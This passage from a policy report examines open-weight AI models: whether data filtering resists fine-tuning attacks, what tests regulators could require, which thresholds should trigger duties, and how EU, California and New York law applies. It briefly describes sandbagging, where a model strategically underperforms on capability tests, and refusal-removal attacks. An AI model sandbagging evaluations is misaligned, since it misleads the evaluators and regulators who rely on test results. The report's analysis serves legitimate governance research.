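Good data may be harder to obtain than computing power. The question set and documents that O'Brien and colleagues used cost their makers more than $200,000, and assembling truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise. But most viral protein sequences are already public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering may have to be combined with controls on access to the models or the data.

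*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) added active suppression to filtering. An ordinary training step adjusts a model's weights to reduce its prediction error. After every 50 such steps on filtered text, Glarou and Jaggi took one step, of adjustable strength, to increase the error on some of the removed documents. This makes the model worse at the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for that subject.

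The largest model, with about a billion weights, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical text to match an unfiltered model, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone grew from 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest, which is encouraging for using the method at scale. But the barrier is still low in absolute terms, since 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's original training text.

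| Safeguard | Largest model tested | Attack it faced | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier tamper-resistant methods | Various | Several hundred steps or fewer | Undone | O'Brien and colleagues |
| Filtering of biology text | 6.9 billion weights | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | Held, but failed when users also supplied the knowledge | O'Brien and colleagues |
| Filtering of viral proteins | 3 billion weights | $47 to $79 of computing | Undone | Maiwald and colleagues |
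| Filtering of medical text | 1 billion weights | 0.10 million tokens | Undone | Glarou and Jaggi |
| Filtering and suppression of medical text | 1 billion weights | 2.09 million tokens | Undone | Glarou and Jaggi |

The token counts are not directly comparable across studies because O'Brien and colleagues measured whether a model could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical text.

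Evidence from commercial models is more limited. OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. But Wallace and colleagues found that the model's biology scores were in line with those of o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose training data had not been reduced in the same way. Moonshot reportedly reduced the hacking data used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Neither model can be compared with a version trained on the full data, so the cuts may have had some effect. Thinking Machines suggests that filtering could work in biology because much of the knowledge depends on specific findings in specific documents, but concedes that a capable model might work out what the filter removed.

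### What a regulator could ask for

Nobody can test every way of altering a model, so a regulator cannot reasonably demand proof that it is safe. The regulator can instead demand evidence that an adversary with specified skills, data and money tried and failed to make the model more dangerous than a specified level.

To support that claim, the developer could report results at several attack budgets, stated in dollars as well as training steps. "Withstood $50 of computing" is far more useful to an official than "withstood 10,000 steps," even when both describe the same experiment. The tests should cover retraining that teaches the model dangerous skills, retraining that makes it comply with harmful requests, and attacks that need no retraining. Testers should also give the model a browser and relevant documents, which can supply any information filtered out of its training data.

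A developer that relies on filtering should tell the regulator what it removed and how it checked the result. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers mentioned filtering but none gave those details. A developer that relies on a comparison with existing open models should attack those models the same way it attacks its own, and also report the result against a fixed baseline.

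Outside testers need access to the weights, or at least the ability to fine-tune the model, and enough time before the upload for their findings to affect the decision. Governments have some of the necessary skills, as UK AISI and CAISI showed with their joint hacking tests of Kimi K3. The developer should also say in advance which results would stop the release, because otherwise it can choose its standard after seeing the scores. Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has not yet decided what evidence should justify or halt each step towards open weights.

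Özcan and colleagues would open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated. Supporters of open release can fairly object that this puts the burden of proof on the developers least able to meet it. A university cannot spend millions of dollars attacking its own model, and a rule requiring it to do so would leave open development to a few large companies. Regulators could reduce this burden by requiring the full set of tests only for models whose abilities are already near a dangerous level, and by offering public testing to developers who cannot pay for their own.

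### What tests cannot show

Even a thorough attack gives only a lower bound on the danger, because another attacker may do better. Wallace and colleagues list several possible weaknesses in their attack, including small training sets and simple tools. They also did not try putting back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. The weights stay available while attackers' tools and data improve, so a test in 2025 cannot establish what someone could do with the same weights in 2027.

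Test scores are also an uncertain guide to harm. Most of OpenAI's biology tests were harmless stand-ins for difficult steps in making a weapon. Maiwald and colleagues say that no benchmark yet links a protein model's scores to biological risk. A low score on a necessary step is reassuring, but a high score doesn't show whether a novice could complete all the other steps.

Both gpt-oss and Inkling passed largely because they added little to what people could already download. The developer of the first open model to reach a new level of hacking skill, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did, cannot make that argument. It could still argue that defenders such as hospitals, banks and software companies have had time to prepare, but no test of the weights can confirm that. Thinking Machines treats defenders' readiness as half of the release decision and lists how to measure it as an open question.

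## What should trigger duties, computing power, capability, reach or added risk?

Lawmakers who want to require developers to attack their own models before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, have to decide which models the duty covers. They need a threshold, a measurable line that triggers a legal duty when a model or developer crosses it. Choosing one is difficult because the measures officials can check most easily are only loosely related to danger.

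### Training compute

Training compute is the most common trigger. EU law sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order, since revoked, set one of 10²⁶. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defends compute as a first filter. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and a developer that cuts its compute gets a weaker model unless its methods improve. Training costs rise with compute, so small developers mostly fall below the thresholds. The paper estimates that a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $7 million and one of 10²⁶ about $70 million, counting only the chips for the final run.

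A developer can estimate the figure with one multiplication:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights active for each token and D is the number of training tokens. Passing one token through the model takes about two operations per active weight, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the weights takes about four more.

| Model | Active weights (N) | Training tokens (D) | 6 × N × D |
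|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | 104 billion | 16 trillion (assumed) | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | 104 billion | 160 trillion (assumed) | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |

The simple formula works well for Llama. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, compared it with a detailed count that allows for long training texts. The detailed count was 4.06 × 10²⁵ operations, about 6% higher than the formula's result.

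The developer knows the model's size and the amount of training data before training starts, so it can notify a regulator months before it has a model to publish. Officials can check the compute it reports by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed the developer achieved. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of top speed, they would need about 67 days to train Llama. If a developer rented the same cluster for the same time but reported a tenth of the compute, officials would have reason to question the report.

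Erben and colleagues suggest requiring two estimates of training compute, one based on hardware use and the other on the model's parameter count and amount of training data. The two usually agree to within a factor of two, and the proposal would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. Cloud companies could confirm the hardware figures, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Publishing the weights lets anyone check the parameter count but not the amount of training data.

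### What the compute count leaves out

DeepSeek-V3 is a sparse model, meaning it uses only some of its 671 billion weights for each token. Counting all of them would put its training compute at 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eighteen times the figure in the table, and move it from well below the EU line to well above it. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only active weights, because only those take part in the arithmetic. This counts operations correctly, but a sparse model can store more knowledge than a dense one trained with the same compute.

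Under the assumed figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro, its main training run would fall almost exactly on the EU's 10²⁵ threshold if Moonshot used about as much text as Meta used for Llama. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶, partly because 10²⁵ captures older models that probably pose no systemic risk. But Kimi would cross the higher threshold only if Moonshot had used about 160 trillion tokens or a great deal of compute in later training. The higher threshold could therefore miss an open-weight model that AISI found comparable to Mythos 5 at hacking.

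Distillation makes the training compute count even less reliable, because the count leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes distillation as separating a model's abilities from the original training run.

It is unclear even whether the computing used to generate training text should count. A model needs about two operations per active weight to write a token, so one with 100 billion active weights uses about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to write a trillion tokens. If the developer generates a hundred answers for each one it keeps, producing a trillion usable tokens takes about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU threshold, before training begins. Erben and colleagues would leave out synthetic data that other projects could reuse, and they note that auditors would struggle to tell which model wrote it. However, the AI Act's preamble lists generating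 synthetic data among the activities that count.

A model can also perform better by using more computing power on each question, for instance by reasoning at length or writing many answers and choosing the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, gives the hypothetical example of an ability that might need 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but only 10²⁴ in one that uses more compute at run time. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* favors including run-time compute in any measure of performance, while Erben and colleagues leave it out of developers' totals because it happens downstream. The second view is more practical for open-weight models because a developer cannot know how much compute others will use to run a copy. Testers can still give the model ample run-time compute when they measure what it can do.

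Fine-tuning adds little to a model's total training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that it typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. Erben and colleagues examined a version of Llama 3.1 405B trained to prefer more useful answers, for which this stage took about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the original run. Total training compute therefore cannot show whether someone has fine-tuned a model to teach it a dangerous skill.

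Specialised biology models may never come near a general threshold, because they typically need about a hundredth of the compute. The revoked US order set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler were unsure that this made sense, because data quality matters more for such models and many laboratories could afford to train models above a low threshold, perhaps too many for officials to keep up with.

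### Moving the line

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. A regulator that wants to cover every model above a fixed level of ability must therefore keep lowering its compute threshold, which brings in more start-ups and universities, while one that wants to cover only the leading models must keep raising the threshold. Erben and colleagues prefer the second aim and would set the threshold to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models. That approach is sensible for anticipating new capabilities, but it works less well for open weights, because a published model does not become less capable when better ones overtake it.

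One alternative is effective compute, the actual count multiplied by an estimate of how much more efficient training methods have become since a chosen date. If methods had become four times as efficient, DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴ would count as 1.3 × 10²⁵ and cross the EU threshold. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now because experts do not agree on how to measure the efficiency gains.

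The EU shows how hard it is to adjust a threshold once it is law. France and Germany pushed to raise it to ease the burden on local companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision, along with a way for developers to rebut the classification. The following spring, tens of models were about to pass the threshold, and the Commission had still not committed to changing it (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The unit that evaluates such models had 36 staff, which would be one person for every two models if it had 72 to examine (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

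### Turning a dangerous capability into a test

A capability threshold is based directly on what a model can do. A typical wording is that the model "materially helps a novice build a weapon". Before anyone can test this, the regulator has to specify what training a novice may have, which weapon and steps count, what other help the novice already has, and what numerical threshold "materially" refers to.

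The most direct test is a controlled trial. Testers randomly assign novices to two groups, both with internet access, and give one group the model with its refusals removed. Everyone attempts harmless laboratory work that requires the same skills as the dangerous work. The model crosses the threshold if it, say, doubles the success rate.

Such a trial is expensive because it needs many participants to separate a real effect from chance. Suppose that 10% of novices succeed without the model and 20% succeed with it. With 50 people in each group, the margin of error on that ten-point difference is about 14 points, so testers could not tell a doubling from no help. They would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A finding of "no significant advantage" can therefore mean that the model gives little help or that the trial was too small.

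Most developers use quicker substitutes, such as written questions about laboratory protocols. Someone then has to judge which score corresponds to material help. Heim and Koessler add that small changes in a question's wording can greatly change a model's answers, and that failing a test does not prove that a model lacks the ability.

Developers also have a reason to want low scores. They can choose tests that are likely to produce them, or train a model to do badly on the tests they expect. A model might also underperform strategically without the developer intending it, which researchers call sandbagging. Testers who have the weights can fine-tune the model on correct answers, which may reveal an ability that ordinary questions did not.

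Erben and colleagues worry that the model a company submits for benchmark testing may differ from the one it deploys. Open weights make such a switch detectable, because officials can compare digital fingerprints of the tested and published files, and outsiders can repeat the tests. A developer that cheated would risk exposure, but only after the release.

Regulators could measure capability more broadly by combining many benchmarks into one score. Erben and colleagues describe doing this with principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted mix of scores on which models differ most. A separate study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, proposes two triggers, one based on general capability and the other on safety benchmarks. For open-weight models, the second trigger should measure dangerous knowledge and skills rather than refusals.

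Any test will produce some inconclusive results, and the law has to specify what happens then. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, argues that governments should restrict open models only when the evidence of risk reaches a minimum level of confidence. A developer could then publish after an inconclusive trial, but would have to wait under the stricter standard that Özcan and colleagues propose. The dispute is easier to settle when the legal consequences are mild. For example, an unclear result could reasonably lead to more testing even if it could not justify a ban.

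### Comparing a model with what is already open

Lawmakers could also base a trigger on added, or marginal, risk. Heim and Koessler regard risk estimates as the ideal measure in principle but too immature to decide which safeguards a developer must adopt. There is little historical data, many different things could go wrong, and the estimates rest largely on expert judgment. In practice, a rule about added risk would probably end up comparing capabilities, and a developer could publish freely if its model was no more capable than the best one already open.

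Such a rule would be fairly easy to apply, because testers can run both models through the same tasks. Developers would also not have to prove again that a familiar level of capability is acceptable.

But this rule ties the permitted level to the best open model, so the level can only rise, because nobody can recall published weights. A single developer anywhere in the world can raise it for everyone. Once Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, a country with this rule would have had to let its own companies publish models just as good at hacking, even if its officials thought Z.ai had made a serious mistake. Test error can also raise the level, because a slightly stronger model that passes by luck becomes the standard for the next one.

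The rule also gives developers a reason to let a careless rival go first, because the first company to reach a new level has to meet every duty while those that follow meet none. A fixed ceiling would limit this incentive. A developer could rely on the comparison with existing models only below the ceiling, and would otherwise have to test its model and justify the release even if something similar was already available. These duties would prevent less harm once an equally capable model was public, but the later model may still be cheaper to run or easier to fine-tune, and testing would show whether those differences matter.

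A different kind of relative threshold would keep open models some distance behind the best closed ones. AI Frontiers notes that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was behind the closed frontier, but objects that requiring such a gap in general would leave everyone dependent on a few companies for the best AI. The gap gives defenders time to prepare, but the permitted level rises as closed models improve, whether or not defenders have used that time. The EU's definition of "high-impact capabilities" also refers to the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler read it as covering a changing group, so a model could drop out without any change in its capabilities.

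### Reach and money

Some harms depend on how many people use a model. In another study for the Commission, Röttger, Hovy and colleagues define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a model, excluding those who only read its output. They are mainly concerned with bias. A chatbot that gives slanted answers about politics may hardly affect one user but could shift public opinion if millions rely on it. The researchers do not expect reach alone to cause a catastrophe, but they think these smaller harms are almost certainly happening already, including with models far from the frontier.

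The AI Act presumes that a model has a high impact once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Röttger and colleagues propose that companies above a certain size report their monthly users. The EU's AI Office would add up the figures for each model, exempt providers with a few thousand users, and might impose more oversight on models that reach millions, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*.

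The developer of an open-weight model cannot count all of its users because it does not see who runs the copies. Röttger and colleagues would place the duty on whoever makes the model available to users, which for open weights often means an inference host. This would still leave private copies uncounted. Download figures are a poor substitute, since one download may serve a million people or none. They are also a poor guide to capability. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were about 400 times larger than others.

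Reach has a more basic weakness as a guard against misuse. Officials can measure it only after release, and an attacker needs just one copy.

A developer's revenue is easier to check, since larger companies already keep audited accounts. It indicates who can afford testing, lawyers and security staff, but not what a model can do. A rule based on revenue alone would cover a small translation model from Amazon and could miss a very capable one from a start-up that relies on investors' money. The House Homeland Security Committee's account of loss-making Chinese developers with state support suggests that such a gap is realistic. A law would also have to count the whole corporate group's revenue, or a large company could avoid the rule by publishing through a small subsidiary.

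Training cost is closer to compute as a trigger. Erben and colleagues consider it workable but with few advantages over counting operations. Regulators would have to decide whether to include salaries and failed experiments, and keep adjusting the threshold as computing gets cheaper. At the rate the study cites, about 1.35 times more computing per dollar each year, the same run costs half as much after roughly two years and four months.

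### Using a cheap measure to choose what to test

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that compute, capability and risk thresholds have different functions and cannot replace one another. Heim and Koessler combine them in stages. A compute threshold selects models for notification and testing, and the test results then determine which safeguards the developer needs. The EU already regulates online platforms in this way. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users must assess the risks they create, but the number of users does not determine what they must do about those risks.

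The main risk of this design is that a dangerous model missed by the first filter never gets the closer test. Suppose developers publish 200 models in a year and ten are dangerous. If the filter selects nine of the ten, along with 41 harmless models, only 50 models need close testing. If the closer tests then recognise 80% of the dangerous models they examine, the regulator finds about seven of the ten. The filter should therefore err towards selecting too many models, provided that a false alarm leads only to a test.

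Compute should not be the only trigger for duties on open-weight models. A sparse or distilled model below the compute threshold could still qualify for testing if it scores high on a short set of benchmarks, and the regulator could ask developers which models they distilled. The regulator also needs the power to designate a specific model. The AI Act allows this, which Erben and colleagues cite as a reason not to lower the compute threshold every time a small model turns out to be powerful. A developer whose model crosses the threshold but proves harmless should be able to be released from the duties.

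AI Frontiers argues that legal thresholds create an abrupt jump from few duties to uncertain liability, and that this is hardest on open developers. That is a good reason to make the first duties light, and the objection is much weaker if crossing the first threshold requires only a notice and a test.

### Which trigger fits which duty

Heim and Koessler suggest a useful rule, that cruder measures should trigger cheaper and less final duties. For open-weight models, it leads to roughly this arrangement:

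| Duty | Suitable trigger | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the regulator of a planned model | Training compute | The developer can estimate it before training |
| Test for dangerous abilities before publishing | Compute or a high benchmark score | A false alarm costs a test, not the release |
| Delay publication or limit access | A dangerous ability above a fixed level | Compute, reach and revenue are too loosely related to severe harm |
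| Use a shorter set of tests | No more capable than existing open models, and below the fixed ceiling | Repeating every test would add little |
| Report user numbers and check for bias | Reach, as counted by hosts and other services | The harm grows with use |
| Pay for outside testing | Revenue of the whole corporate group | It reflects the ability to pay |

The testing duty has support on both sides of the debate. AI Frontiers opposes restrictions based on speculative risks but would, if necessary, accept requiring frontier developers to obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with bodies such as CAISI or AISI, and document their decision. Delaying or limiting a release is far more contentious and would depend on the least mature measurements.

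## What do current laws ask of someone who publishes weights?

In late 2026, the EU's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California and New York require developers to document, test, disclose and report, but not to get permission before publishing a model's weights. All three use training compute to decide which developers have these duties, but their thresholds differ. The EU's heaviest duties start at 10²⁵ FLOP and the two states' duties at 10²⁶, so the developer of a model between those thresholds has the full set of duties in the EU and none in California or New York.

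### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and serve as the basis for many products. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. It generally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ FLOP and the model can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow exceptions, such as a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech. The Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines, but they are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

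Article 53 of the EU AI Act gives providers four main duties. A provider must keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it to regulators on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the content it used for training. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

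Under EU rules, a developer that uploads its model to someone else's repository is the provider, rather than the repository. The upload counts as placing the model on the EU market if people there can download it and the developer is acting commercially, even if it charges nothing. Moonshot and Z.ai therefore have the same duties as Mistral. A developer can stay outside the rules by clearly excluding distribution and use in the EU. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company becomes the provider.

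### The open-source exemption

A provider that releases a model as free and open source is exempt from both documentation duties and does not have to appoint a representative. It must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of its training data, because published weights reveal little about that data.

To qualify for the exemption, the licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. The provider must also publish the model's weights, architecture and usage information. The European Commission lists several terms that disqualify a licence, including limits to research use, bans on redistribution, extra conditions above a certain number of users, and separate commercial licences for particular uses. Charging for use above a certain scale also ends the exemption.

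The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences on models such as gpt-oss and Gemma 4 fit this definition. The licences on Kimi K3, Muse Spark Open and Ergo probably do not, because they require large hosting businesses to sign a separate agreement. Many releases that the industry calls open-source would therefore get no relief in Europe.

The Commission accepts that a provider can impose some safety restrictions and still qualify for the exemption. A licence may prohibit uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate and does not unfairly single out particular groups. The provider may also verify users' identities before they download the model, as long as it does not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

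### Above 10²⁵ FLOP

The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. *Recital 104* in the Act's preamble states that an open-source licence is not enough to excuse such a model from the rules.

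The provider then has all the duties in Article 53 and several more. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, it must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse.

These duties begin before the main training run, when the Commission expects a developer to estimate how much compute the model will use. It also expects the developer to notify it within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold. The estimate may be off by up to 30%. It must include the compute used to generate any training text that is not public, even text the developer throws away, but not the compute used to train a stronger model that this one is distilled from.

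When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue that its model is not among the most advanced and should be exempt from the extra duties. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to reclassify a model, which is sensible for open weights because users can remove the safeguards. The standard for "most advanced" rises over time, so a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP has a better chance of reclassification now than it would have had in 2024.

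The developer can publish without waiting for a reply to its notification, which is not an application for approval. It can show that it complies by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. A developer that does not sign the code must explain its own methods of complying and may face more requests for information and for access to test its model.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and request that a provider reduce a risk or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1 405B, have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the Act in July 2026, changed the timetable for high-risk uses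 but left the general-purpose model rules in place, according to DLA Piper (2026).

### Who answers for a modified model

People constantly fine-tune, merge and compress open-weight models, and the Commission does not want to treat all of them as providers. It considers someone who modifies a model to be the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute.

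That threshold is very high. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The fine-tuned version that Erben and colleagues examined used about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 25,000 times less. If whoever modifies the model cannot find or estimate the original compute, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The European Commission says that few modifications may currently meet the threshold.

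Someone who spends a few thousand dollars removing a model's refusals is therefore unlikely to become its provider. The Commission could argue that the change significantly increases systemic risk, whatever it cost, because the one-third compute threshold is only an indicator. But the Commission says in its own FAQ that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they pass that threshold, and a hobbyist could reasonably rely on that.

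The rules are even less clear for merged models. The Commission counts the compute used to train every model that went into the merge. Two models trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each would therefore produce a merged model with 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold for systemic risk. Yet averaging their weights takes almost no compute, so under the one-third test, the person who merged them has barely modified them.

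Responsibility for small modifications seems to stay with the original developer. The Commission justifies the one-third threshold partly by saying that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. That implies that a provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, including removing refusals and further training in hacking. On this reading, an open-weight developer's risk assessment should include attacking its own model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

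### Managing risk after the weights are out

The Commission expects providers to assess and reduce systemic risk throughout a model's "lifecycle", which starts with the main training run and continues while people use the model. The same duty applies to open-weight developers, although they cannot monitor or filter use of the model on other people's computers.

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can still retest them when researchers find new ways to attack them, watch repositories for versions with the safeguards removed, and collect reports of misuse. If it finds a serious problem, it can warn likely targets, ask repositories to remove files and inference hosts to add filters, and change its plans for the next model. Someone who already has a private copy can ignore these measures.

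How much a developer must do after publication is open to dispute. On one view, it complies by doing whatever is still feasible. The Commission's guidelines give this view some support by calling for measures that are "effective, adequate, and proportionate" to the risks. But the word "effective" also supports a stricter view, under which a developer that knows it will be unable to reduce a serious risk after publication must reduce it beforehand or keep the weights private. The stricter view fits better with a continuing duty, because otherwise a developer could escape most of that duty by publishing, the one step that makes the risk impossible to control.

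The power of recall has the same limit, since a recall would not reach private copies, but it could put pressure on hosts that want to stay on good terms with regulators. The threat of a fine may do more, because it can influence the developer before the upload. The cybersecurity duty also changes once the weights are public. Protecting them from theft no longer serves a purpose, but the developer still needs to stop attackers from replacing its official files with altered ones.

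### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", who have trained or started training a model using, or intending to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. The text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from the AGORA archive of AI laws, counts any fine-tuning by the developer towards that total. A small company that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model does not become a frontier developer, because it neither uses nor intends to use that much computing power itself.

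The law has no exemption for open weights. It defines "deploy" as making a model available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, which covers uploading weights. Sharing a model with outsiders mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so a developer can arrange outside tests before the disclosure duties begin.

Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it deploys a model, giving the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. Developers whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. These larger developers must summarise their risk assessments in their deployment reports and describe how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from their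 internal use of frontier models, normally every three months.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping human control.

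The definition excludes information that is already publicly available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (the law's term for a general-purpose model). A developer can therefore cite a textbook or a website, but not an earlier open-weight model that gives the same instructions. This is stricter than the comparison OpenAI made for gpt-oss, and it prevents one careless release from lowering the standard for the next.

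The law requires much less of developers after publication. The framework has to describe how the company secures "unreleased" weights, but this requirement no longer applies to weights once the company publishes them. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. An open-weight developer will discover fewer incidents because it cannot see how people use their copies. Reportable incidents include unauthorised modification of the weights that leads to death or injury. It is unclear whether this covers changes made by a user who had permission to modify the model but broke the licence's safety terms.

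The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from developers above the revenue threshold. A start-up below it that trains a 10²⁶ model with investors' money must still publish the short report, but faces no civil penalty under this law if it doesn't. Lawmakers acknowledged in the law's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may be dangerous enough to need further legislation. A state agency must review the law's definitions every year from January 2027.

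### New York's RAISE Act

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and an amended one, much closer to California's law, in March 2026. The act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same definition of "deploy" as California does, and it also has no exemption for open weights. It exempts universities in the state for academic research.

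New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. The period starts when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Large developers must also file a statement with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, renew it every two years and share the cost of running the office. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

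The original act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra. That clause could have applied to strong models, including open-weight ones, that needed relatively little training of their own. The amendment removed it, so a distilled model is covered only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations.

The law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in New York. Anyone can run an open-weight model there, so its developer could find it hard to argue that the law doesn't cover it. Companies that only host a model or build on one have no duties under the act, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out. The law firm also warns that both state laws could be prime targets for the Trump administration, which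 has directed federal agencies to challenge state AI rules it considers too burdensome.

### What SB 1047 tried to do

California's legislature had earlier passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and other critical harms. The duty would also have covered derivative models, including copies that other people had fine-tuned. The original developer would have remained responsible for a derivative until someone spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations fine-tuning it, at which point it would have counted as a new model.

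The bill also required developers, before training a model, to be able to shut it down completely. Supporters of open models objected that nobody could shut down a model once its weights were published. Lawmakers responded by limiting the duty to models and derivatives under the developer's control. Developers could then comply, but the duty no longer covered private copies, where a dangerous model would be hardest to stop.

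The duty of care was the bigger problem for open release, because a developer would have had to consider, before releasing the weights, what strangers could do with a modified copy. Newsom's main objection, however, was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost without considering where people used them. SB 53 kept a compute threshold but dropped the shutdown duty and the responsibility for derivatives. It requires the developers it covers to disclose how they manage risk and to follow the plan they publish, but it sets no level of danger at which they must hold a model back.

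### Washington's voluntary framework

No federal statute in the United States imposes comparable duties on open-weight developers. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary scheme focused on hacking. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether their model qualifies and can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order says that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

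Agencies had 60 days to design the framework. They still had not published it in mid-October, and Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders did not know which models it covered. Conner calls the scheme a "de facto" licensing system, which implies that developers have less choice than "voluntary" suggests.

The best public account of how the White House's AI framework treats open weights is Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, which reports that the White House does not plan to release the framework's text. According to Axios, companies can submit closed models for review, and the framework states that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. That wording does not rule out government tests before release, when they would be most useful. An American developer could presumably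 still offer its weights for testing, but nothing public requires it to.

Critics interviewed by Axios worry that this treatment favours Chinese developers, who publish many of the best open models and have little reason to seek Washington's approval. The framework's defenders can answer that a voluntary scheme could not have bound foreign companies anyway. Both points are fair, but the government still has no advance notice of the open-weight releases that concern it most.

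### China's rules on services and releases

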